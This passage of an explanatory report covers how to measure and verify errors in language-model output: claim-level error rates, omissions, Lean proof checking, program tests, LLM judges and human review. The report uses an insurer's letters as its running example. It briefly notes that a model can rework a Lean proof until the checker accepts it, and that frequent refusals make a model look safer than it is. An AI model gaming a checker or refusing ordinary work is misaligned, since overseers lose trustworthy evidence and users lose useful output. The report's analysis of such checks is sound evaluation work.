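| Claims that the program could not settle | 5.19% | 10.57% | 7.92% | 6.71% |
| Memos with at least one contradicted claim | 36.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Contradicted claims per faulty memo | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A memo contained about 50 to 60 claims on average, so even a low error rate per claim left errors in about four memos in ten. Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the smallest share of memos with errors, because its errors clustered in fewer memos. Someone who had to correct the memos might prefer clustered errors, but the rate per claim is little help in judging whether a memo is safe to send.

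The program did not count claims it could not settle as errors. If all of them were wrong, the error rate would be 7–12% instead of 1–2%. The unsettled claims included some about events after the reporting period, because nothing in the filings directly contradicted them. People reviewed 200 of the contradictions the program found and confirmed 188, so false alarms were rare. It is less clear how many errors the program missed, because the preprint leaves the results of its audit of "verified" claims blank.

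The errors also varied in severity. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found growth figures with the wrong sign, numbers from an adjacent row of a table, and confusion between operating cash flow and free cash flow. A wrong sign could reverse a memo's conclusion, but the study gives every contradicted claim the same weight.

### Omissions

Luo and colleagues counted it as an error when a memo falsely said that information was missing, but not when the memo left the information out. One Codex memo on Home Depot said in three places that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. The memo would have had a lower error rate if it had omitted the figure. False statements that information was missing made up 132 of Codex's 402 contradicted claims.

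A measure based only on wrong claims therefore rewards short and evasive text. A letter to the burst-pipe customer could correctly give her policy number, the invoice amount and the date of the incident, but she may still lose money if it doesn't mention that she has 14 days to send photographs.

To count omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the text should contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses lists called rubrics. An answer gains points for each desirable element it includes, so leaving one out lowers the score. But longer answers can collect more points by mentioning more things. On the main test, OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters. Its score was the highest of five models before the deduction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

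On a version of the test for clinicians' tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 out of 100 after the adjustment. An answer can lose points for what it leaves out as well as for false statements, so this score does not mean that 48.2% of the model's statements were wrong. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead counts responses with particular errors in conversations about stroke care. No response from GPT-5.5 or three other models tested in June 2026 contained a hallucination or a critical mistake. The two results are compatible because an answer without serious errors can still lack much of what a clinician wants.

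### Why a claim rate is not a classifier's error rate

A routing model makes one choice per message, so if 4% of its choices are wrong, 4% of messages go to the wrong department. A letter contains many claims, so if 1% of claims are wrong, the share of letters with an error may be 1% or much higher. A letter can also leave out something it should include, which can't happen with a department field that is always filled. A routing error is a mismatch with one label, but the number of errors found in a letter depends partly on how strict the judge is and how finely it divides the text.

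Refusals can distort the comparison further. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models writing code recommend software packages that do not exist. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of responses (2.15%), because it refused 31.5% of the requests and a refusal contains no invented packages. If the insurer counts a missing draft as an error-free letter, a model that often refuses to write will look safe even if it is not very useful.

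Some published rates leave out right answers. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The newsletter karozieminski explains that the 86% is a share of the answers that were not correct. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would therefore answer 57 correctly, answer about 37 incorrectly and decline about six, which is an error rate of about 37% over all questions.

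### A fair comparison for the insurer

The insurer can compare its routing and its draft replies by counting how many of the same messages each gets wrong. It should use a random sample of real mail instead of questions written for a test, because customers make mistakes, such as misremembering their excess, and false details can lower chatbots' scores. When Suzgun and colleagues inserted a subtle false detail into their multiple-choice questions, four chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

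Suppose the insurer draws 400 messages. Before seeing any model output, a senior clerk records the right department for each and lists what a good reply must contain. She then marks every wrong claim and every missing item in the drafts, and decides whether each error, in routing or in a letter, could cost someone money or a missed deadline. These are invented results:

| Measure | Department | Draft reply |
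|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 15 of 400 choices (3.8%) | 72 of 4,800 claims (1.5%) |
| Messages with a wrong item | 15 (3.8%) | 52 (13%) |
| Messages with a wrong item or an omission | 15 (3.8%) | 88 (22%) |
| Messages with a serious error | 3 (0.8%) | 30 (7.5%) |

A letter is ten times as likely as a routing decision to contain a serious error (last row), although the first row makes the letters look more than twice as accurate. The ratio is imprecise because there were only three serious routing errors, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. With 95% confidence, the true serious-error rate is about 0.2–2.2% for routing and 5–10.5% for letters.

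Comparing costs is more direct. If each misdirected message costs $50, as in the earlier example, the 15 errors cost $750, or about $1.90 per message. If the insurer sent the drafts unread, and each serious error in a letter cost $400 and each minor one $5, the 88 faulty drafts would cost $12,290, or about $31 per message.

A second clerk should independently mark some of the same drafts, since the count depends on what each clerk treats as an error. The insurer should also record refusals and unfinished letters separately. If it later tests another model, it needs to use the same messages, lists and definition of a serious error, or a change in the marking could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

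## Checking open-ended output by machine

The insurer's clerk had to read all 400 draft letters to find the errors. She can't do that for 10,000 letters a month, so the insurer wants software to do as much of the checking as possible. Checks on form help little, because the schema permits any text in a letter. Software can also check content, but these checks differ greatly in what a pass guarantees.

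### Levels of verification

The scheme that Yin published in August 2026 is called Verification Autonomy Levels, and it sorts checks into six levels.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the task | The output follows the rules |
| L2 | Something independent of the model, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running a program | The proposed answers are correct, but others may be missing |
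| L3 | A property that software can decide completely | No answer is missing, for that one property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole field | The same, for every property the system covers |
| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible |

Moving from L2 to L3 usually requires a different kind of check rather than more of the same ones. For the mathematics problem with solutions 0 and 2, software can solve the equation and compare its solutions with the model's, which reveals the missing 0. For the customer with two invoices, the insurer's code can list every invoice number it finds in the attachments and compare that list with the record, instead of looking up only the number the model returned.

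Language models that applied the scale's final rules to about 50 checks agreed more with one another (kappa 0.77 to 0.84) than with Yin. Their agreement with one another suggests that the rules are clear enough to follow, but not that the levels are right.

Yin's experiments show that a higher level does not mean fewer errors. A redesign cut false alarms from 92% to 30% in a detector of unusual model behaviour, but the detector stayed at L2. When Yin replaced a handwritten rule for spotting overconfident diagnoses with the Alvarado score, the check rose to L3 but flagged the same three cases. A fact check in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught a contradiction in all 30 runs, though Yin places it at L0 because a language model gives the verdict.

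Yin accepts this and says that a level does not measure reliability. The scale helps identify which errors a check cannot detect, however well it is built. The insurer still has to measure how many of the other errors the check catches.

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the rules of logic | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
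| Program tests | The program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs | Other inputs, and errors in the tests |
| Recalculation | The arithmetic is right | Whether the figures and the formula were the right ones |
| Comparison with a source | A claim agrees with a document | Errors in the document, and anything the text omits |
| LLM judge | Another language model found no fault | Any error which that model also misses |

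### Proof checkers

Research mathematics is a good case for machine checking, because few people are qualified to check it by hand. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. With a proof checker such as Lean, the work has three steps:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem's statement in Lean, including a definition of every term that Lean's library lacks.
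2. A person or a model writes the proof in Lean.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

The kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). For some proofs, machine checking is the only practical option. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

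On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Roughly 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

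A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. None of the three had Lean code, and a proof checker should catch a sign error that breaks an argument.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one in the paper. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

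for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will pass. Accidentally writing a trivially true statement is more dangerous. If the condition had read "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so the statement would be true whatever followed. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think that Lean had confirmed the theorem.

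For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena considers the corollary impressive, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself. Still, someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

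One safeguard is to have a person write the statement first. Lean's official guide describes a tool called comparator, which takes a trusted statement and a proposed proof, runs Lean's kernel on the proof, and checks that it establishes exactly that statement. A model therefore can't pass the check by proving something easier. The person who wrote the statement still has to judge whether it expresses the intended theorem.

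An expert can often, but not always, answer that question by reading a few lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom says it has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, for which the relevant definitions fill about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, no one is known to claim they have checked them all.

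Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean proofs of OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and finds that they do not correspond. A model that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can change the argument until it passes, so a pass does not show that the original proof is correct. The mismatch may matter little for the result. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

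Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it does not prevent an expert from confirming one particular statement.

The insurer faces the same difficulty whenever somebody turns policy wording into code. Suppose the policy deducts the customer's excess, the first part of a loss that she pays herself, once per incident. If a programmer deducts it once per invoice, the code can implement that rule correctly and still underpay every customer who has two invoices for one incident.

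### Program tests

A program test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the insurer has a model write code to calculate the refund when a customer cancels a policy. The premium is €730 a year, or €2 a day. One test checks that a customer who cancels after 100 days gets back €530 for the remaining 265 days, and the code passes. But the policy also entitles anyone who cancels within 14 days to a full refund, and no test covers that case. A customer who cancels after ten days receives €710 instead of €730.

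Many public test sets leave gaps like this. HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 programming problems, most of which have only three to five checks. In Yin's experiment a model passed all 164, but Yin warns that some of the passing programs may well be wrong.

Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set may be much lower. Still, the audit means that many apparent failures by models were faults in the tests.

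A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. The refund code might copy the premium table instead of reading it from the database, so refunds would be wrong after the next price change. Tests that compare today's results would not catch this, but a programmer reading the code probably would.

### Tests that a model writes

Good tests take a long time to write. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctoral students spent 175 hours writing and validating test scripts for 50 scientific programming tasks. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write scripts for the same tasks. The model first wrote a plan that named the files to inspect, the measures to use and the tolerances to allow, then turned the plan into code in response to a second request.

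Both sets of scripts then judged the same 424 programs and gave the same verdict on 87.5%. That sounds high until one learns that the students' scripts had failed most of the programs. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Passes the students' script | Fails the students' script | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the model's script | 39 | 33 | 72 |
| Fails the model's script | 20 | 332 | 352 |
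| Total | 59 | 365 | 424 |

The model's scripts passed 72 programs, but 33 of these (46%) failed the students' scripts. A script that rejected every program would have agreed with the students' scripts 86.1% of the time, almost as often as the model's scripts did. A simpler method, which asked for the whole script in one step, produced that same result.

The scripts were still useful for training. When Moussa and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its own programs that had passed, the share of problems it solved within three attempts rose from 19.6% to 27.4%. Training can work despite many wrong examples if the right ones are common enough, but a company that wants to rely on a particular program needs better evidence than a pass.

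Existing examples of good and bad output can help a model write better checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with outputs that already carry a label, such as correct or incorrect. Their method then works as follows:

1. A language model reads labelled examples and writes several small sets of checks in Python.
2. Software runs each set on the labelled outputs and selects a promising one.
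3. The model receives examples of bad outputs that passed and good ones that failed, and diagnoses the faults in the checks.
4. The model writes up to three revised sets, and the process repeats from step 2 for 20 rounds.

The result is a set of one to six checks that a programmer can read. These are the F1 scores for predicting whether an output was acceptable, first with GPT-5.4 writing the checks and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

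| Task | First version | After the search | On another model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 38.8 / 46.7 | 80.1 / 62.5 | 74.8 / 77.3 |
| Programming | 47.4 / 38.6 | 79.6 / 64.0 | 78.7 / 58.8 |
| Use of software functions | 30.1 / 55.6 | 85.1 / 96.4 | 49.7 / 74.3 |
| Following instructions | 28.5 / 29.4 | 42.6 / 81.5 | 37.1 / 79.5 |

The scores in the third column make the method look better than it is, because the search used the same labelled outputs that produced them. The last column is a better test, though the problems were the same. GPT-5.4's checks on software functions fell from 85.1 in the third column to 49.7 in the last, no better than its first version scored on those outputs. The checks also depend partly on a language model, which extracts the values that the Python code examines. If the model extracts the wrong final answer, the code checks that answer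 instead of the real one.

The insurer could try this with the 400 drafts its clerk has marked. For instance, a model might generate a check that a letter mentions a deadline whenever the claim record contains one. As with the acceptance threshold, the insurer should test the checks on drafts that were not used to build them.

### Recalculation

Many errors in business letters are in the figures, and code can check these by redoing the arithmetic. Suppose the reply to the burst-pipe customer should offer to pay €990, her €1,240 invoice less a €250 excess. Code takes both amounts from the insurer's records, subtracts the excess from the invoice, and compares the result with the figure in the letter. It will always catch a draft that offers €1,090 instead.

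Yin puts recalculation at L1 because it confirms that a computation was done correctly, but not that it was the right computation. If the policy limits emergency plumbing to €800, then €990 is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Code that repeats the model's formula will repeat this mistake, so a programmer should write the formula from the policy terms without looking at what the model did.

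An even safer method is to calculate the amount before the model writes the letter and have code insert it. The model then can't get the amount wrong, but it can still describe it wrongly, for example as a payment the insurer has already made.

### Comparing each claim with a source

Most sentences in a letter are not calculations. To check them, software splits the text into separate claims, finds the part of the file that bears on each one, and decides whether the file supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. The draft to the burst-pipe customer might contain these nine claims:

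| Claim in the draft | What could settle it | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her letter is dated 3 March | The letter | Yes |
| Her policy was in force on 28 February | The customer database | Yes |
| The plumber's invoice is for €1,240 | The invoice | Yes |
| After the excess, €990 remains | The policy record and a calculation | Yes |
| She has 14 days to send photographs | The deadline in the claim record | Yes |
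| Her policy covers sudden leaks | The policy wording | Partly |
| The floor may be covered after an inspection | The policy wording and its exclusions | Partly |
| The burst pipe ruined the floor | An inspection | No |
| An inspector will call her next week | Next week's events | No |

Code can settle the first five claims by comparing values. The two claims about cover require interpreting the policy wording, and software can at most find the relevant clause and have a language model compare the meaning. No document on file shows what ruined the floor. A calendar entry could show that the inspector's call is planned, but not that it will happen.

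A claim that the file supports can still be false because the file itself may be wrong. For example, the plumber may have overcharged or invented the work. A letter can also mislead even when the file supports every claim in it. "Your policy covers sudden leaks" is true, but a customer whose cupboard has smelled of damp since Christmas also needs to know that the policy excludes gradual damage. Only a list of what the letter must contain, like the clerk's, would reveal that omission.

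Splitting the text can introduce errors. "The floor may be covered after an inspection" can become "the floor is covered", so the software checks a claim that isn't in the letter. Yin had this problem in a system that broke mathematics problems into parts, checked each part and combined the answers. The checking program passed all 42 of its tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong parts to check or altered the answer afterwards. The full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model working alone solved all 20 every time. The insurer's software should therefore keep the original sentence beside each claim and run its last checks on the finished letter.

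*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) tests claim checking in work very like an insurer's. The system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. A small language model drafts each chapter on the expert's own computer, because he is not allowed to send case files to an outside provider.

HAIMEDA checks the source material before the model writes anything. To describe the damage, for example, the model needs either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the software does not call the model. After drafting, the software checks dates, numbers and identifiers for exact matches, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For whole statements, it combines five measures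 of how similar the draft is to the source, including shared words and similar meaning.

The researchers planted false content in some texts and removed important content from others. They ran 100 tests of each part:

| Part of the system | False content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the material before drafting | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
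| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

Exact comparison still missed 17% of the false values, probably because the software has to recognise a value in the text before comparing it. False statements are harder to detect, since they can closely resemble true ones. Missing statements are harder still, because the draft contains nothing to compare and the software has to infer the omission from a poor match. The planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those a model makes by itself.

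The expert timed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long and searching documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%. Six reports by one expert give only a rough indication, but they show why an insurer should count the time people spend on warnings and corrections as well as the time saved on drafting.

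### Language models as judges

Many qualities of a letter, such as whether it answers the customer's question, cannot be expressed as values that code can compare. Developers often use an LLM judge to check these qualities. The judge receives the customer's message, the draft and instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or score. A judge is an L0 check, so a pass is not a guarantee. How well a judge performs in practice depends heavily on what it is given to compare the text with.

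In 2025, Chandak and colleagues tested how much having the right answer helps a model judge another model's answers. They used difficult mathematics problems, where a program could establish which answers were right. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, judged the answers with and without the right answer. Its agreement with the program was 0.72 without the right answer and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it had the right answer.

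The small model only had to check whether two expressions meant the same thing, which did not require solving the problem. The insurer has no reference letter for this morning's mail, but it can give the judge the policy clause, the claim record and a list of required points. These partly substitute for a reference letter and bring the judge's task closer to matching.

Judges can also agree well with people on simple questions. In Moussa and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 checked whether programs had produced complete and meaningful output, and it matched a person's verdict 92.3% of the time. This result does not extend to harder questions, such as whether a video supports a claim, on which judges' rejection rates differed widely.

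Judges have known biases too. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe them as inconsistent and too easily swayed by text that merely sounds plausible. When a judge chooses between two drafts, the choice may depend on which draft comes first, as it does when models choose from a list. The insurer can test for these faults on letters that its clerk has already approved:

| Change to an approved letter | What the judge should do |
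|---|---|
| Replace one fact with a false one and leave the style alone | Reject it |
| Delete the deadline | Reject it |
| Add three correct but useless sentences | Give it no higher score |
| Show the same two drafts in the opposite order | Prefer the same draft |
| Submit the same letter five times | Give the same verdict |

The insurer should also confirm that the judge is running. In Yin's test of NeMo Guardrails, one setting appeared to switch on the fact check but had no effect unless a second setting was also on. With only the first setting on, all 30 contradictory statements passed without any warning. Sending a letter with a known error through the live system every day would expose a fault like this.

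### How many errors a judge leaves

Suppose 10% of 1,000 outputs are bad. A judge catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 170 outputs, more than half of which are good. It passes 830, of which 20 are bad, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%.

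The judge's verdict is right for 890 of the 1,000 outputs, or 89%, compared with 90% for a judge that passed everything. A supplier who quotes only the rate of agreement with experts has therefore left out the two figures that matter: the share of bad outputs that the judge catches, d, and the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, f. If b is the share of outputs that are bad to begin with, the share of bad outputs among those passed is

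b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

With the values above, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81) = 2.4%. The same judge gives very different results when b changes:

| Bad outputs at the start | Bad outputs among those passed | Bad outputs among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 77% |

If the insurer improves its drafting model until only 1% of letters are bad, about 13 in every 14 flagged letters will be fine, and the clerks who read them may start to ignore the flags.

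The share of bad outputs that a judge catches is hard to measure, because the test needs many bad outputs. The clerk found 30 serious errors in her 400 drafts. If the judge catches 24 of those 30, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. Across that range, between 1.0% and 4.6% of the passed outputs in the example above would be bad.

A second judge helps only if it catches what the first one missed. If it were equally good and its errors were independent, it would catch 16 of the 20 remaining bad outputs, leaving 4 among 729 good ones, or 0.5%. If it made the same mistakes as the first judge, all 20 would remain. With two language models that have read the same misleading letter, the result will probably fall between these two cases, so the insurer should measure the pair together instead of multiplying their separate error rates. A lookup or a recalculation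 is often a better second check because its mistakes have different causes.

Suppose the judge does as well on the insurer's own letters, 7.5% of which contain a serious error. Of 10,000 drafts a month, it flags 600 of the 750 with serious errors and 925 of the other 9,250. The remaining 8,475 include 150 letters with a serious error, or 1.8%. At $400 per letter with a serious error, sending the unflagged drafts unread would cost the insurer $60,000 a month.

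## Organising human review

People can find some of the errors that an LLM judge passes, but they also miss errors and have limited time. The insurer has to decide which outputs people read, when, and with what help.

### Four forms of review

| Form of review | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every output before use | Gives a person a chance to stop each error | The work grows with the volume |
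| Flagged outputs only | Puts the time where errors are most likely | Errors that nothing flagged go through |
| A random sample | Measures the error rate | Most individual errors stay in place |
| After a complaint | Corrects what customers report | Customers don't report every error |

Reviewing flagged outputs works for bounded choices, such as which department to pick, if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to set a threshold with the cost rule. It also works for extracted fields, because a clerk can check one doubtful policy number without rereading the other six values.

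Drafted letters are a harder case than routing decisions because they contain serious errors far more often and come without a calibrated confidence value. It makes sense to start by reading every letter before it goes out, and to relax this only when tests on the insurer's own drafts support it. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of any letters the insurer accepts unread.

Complaints are a poor substitute for a sample because customers report some errors more often than others. The burst-pipe customer will probably complain if the letter offers her €790 instead of €990, but not if it offers €1,190. If the letter leaves out her 14-day deadline, she may complain only after she has missed it. Review prompted by complaints is enough on its own only for errors that customers notice quickly and the insurer can easily reverse.

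Review can also come partway through the work. If a clerk corrects the department before the model drafts a reply, the model may write a different one. Chatrath and colleagues note that an organisation can use saved outputs to test rules for reviewing finished work. But if the review changes what the model does next, the organisation has to run or simulate the whole process again.

### How many errors reviewers catch

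If 10% of drafts contain an error and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones, the share that still contain an error is

0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.03, or 3%.

The 70% detection rate may be optimistic. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and let them edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, so only 25–35% did. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. At a detection rate of 30%, 7% of drafts would still be faulty after review, instead of 3%.

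Reviewers did much better with dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrongly transcribed word may be easier to notice than a fluent false statement, and clinicians may remember what they dictated. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

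Both results come from medicine, so they are only a rough guide to how an insurer's clerks would perform. But they show how much detection can vary with the task, which can determine whether a review is worth doing.

Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and spends four minutes reviewing each draft, so each review costs $2. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,525 drafts the judge flagged that month had a serious error, as did 150 of the 8,475 it passed.

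| | Flagged drafts | Unflagged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading them all | $3,050 | $16,950 |
| Cost of their serious errors, at $400 each | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Detection rate at which reading pays for itself | 1.3% | 28% |

Reading the flagged drafts is worthwhile even if the clerks are careless. Reading the unflagged ones is worthwhile only if the clerks catch at least 28% of the serious errors, and some of the physicians' catch rates were above that figure and some below. Four of the physicians' 18 drafts contained errors, compared with about one in 57 of the insurer's unflagged letters, so the clerks would almost never find anything and may read less closely.

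### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error, 0.9% would still have one after both reviews, compared with 3% after a single review.

Some errors are harder for every reviewer to catch. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average. But two reviewers together miss 0.05² = 0.25% of the easy errors and 0.55² = 30.25% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall. Errors then remain in about 1.5% of drafts.

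More generally, if m is the average chance of missing an error and v is the variance of that chance from one error to another, the share that both reviewers miss is

m² + v

In the example, this is 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. Assuming independence would give only 0.09. The formula also assumes that the reviewers don't influence each other, so a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may add even less.

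In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many things that were not errors.

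Having the same reviewer read the work again may help even less. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a language model that reviewed work repeatedly in one session caught 40% of factual errors, compared with 48% for a review in a separate session. The researchers hypothesise that repetition shifted the model's attention from one type of error to another.

The insurer should therefore give two reviewers different jobs and hide each one's verdict from the other. One clerk could compare names, dates and amounts with the file, while the other reads the policy wording and looks for missing information. Each reading costs $2, so double review is easiest to justify for letters that refuse a claim or offer a large payment.

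### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. For each faulty draft, between four and eight of the 20 physicians made edits but did not adequately correct the error. An insurer therefore can't treat an edit as evidence that a clerk checked the facts.

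Every physician in the experiment worked from drafts, so the results do not show how many errors the physicians would have made without drafts. Some of the misses may have been ordinary lapses of attention.

Showing reviewers the model's answer before they decide changes their task. A clerk who sees only a letter has to work out where it belongs. If the screen already shows the category "policy changes", she may look only for a reason to reject it, and she may not find one if the answer is wrong but plausible. The suggestion can also prevent a mistake she would have made on her own.

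The insurer could measure both effects on its 2,000 escalated messages a month by showing the model's choice of department for a random half of them. The model is wrong on 15% of these messages. These are invented results:

| Clerks' wrong decisions | Model right (850 messages) | Model wrong (150 messages) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer shown first | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Model's answer hidden | 15 | 5 | 20 |

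The totals are equal, but seeing the model's answer tripled the clerks' errors where the model was wrong and cut them by two-thirds where it was right. If the clerks' error rates in each column stayed the same, hiding the model's answer would be better if it were wrong on more than 15% of the escalated messages, and showing it would be better below 15%.

A third option is to have the clerk record her own choice, then reveal the model's and ask her to look again if they differ. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence for this approach. That study found that designs that make people think before accepting a suggestion ("cognitive forcing") reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did.

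Explanations can even make the problem worse. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which language models' explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept answers that were convincing but wrong.

Recording an independent choice takes longer than confirming a suggestion, but the difference matters little when the clerk is choosing the department from ten options. For a letter, she could write down the decision, the amount and the deadline before she opens the draft.

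### Deciding and creating

On average, people and AI systems working together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. This finding comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The details here are from the paper's abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library.

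Combinations of people and AI often fell short when the task was to make a decision but showed more promise when it was to create something, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own business school. They were also more promising when people were better at the task than the AI.

Giving people the final decision can lower accuracy when they are worse at the task than the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time.

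Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if

b × d > (1 − b) × f

If the model is wrong on 27% of cases and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, she makes the results worse overall if she also changes more than 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. The model's most confident choices of department for the insurer are wrong only 1% of the time. A clerk who corrects 70% of those errors makes the results worse if she changes more than about 0.7% of the right answers to wrong ones.

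Escalation can still be useful because it gives each case to the reviewer or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. In the earlier insurer example, reviewing only the lowest-confidence choices left fewer errors than reviewing all of them or none.

The meta-analysis is partly out of date because its experiments predate current models. Later studies of AI drafts in medicine aren't replications, but they give reason to be less optimistic about creation tasks. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent 919 messages. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 25%. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical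 context and could add editing work. Neither result shows whether the finished replies were better or worse than those clinicians wrote alone.

The expert who tested HAIMEDA did save time overall, so the insurer can't assume either result. It should compare the total time and the quality of finished letters with and without drafts.

### When output grows faster than reviewers' time

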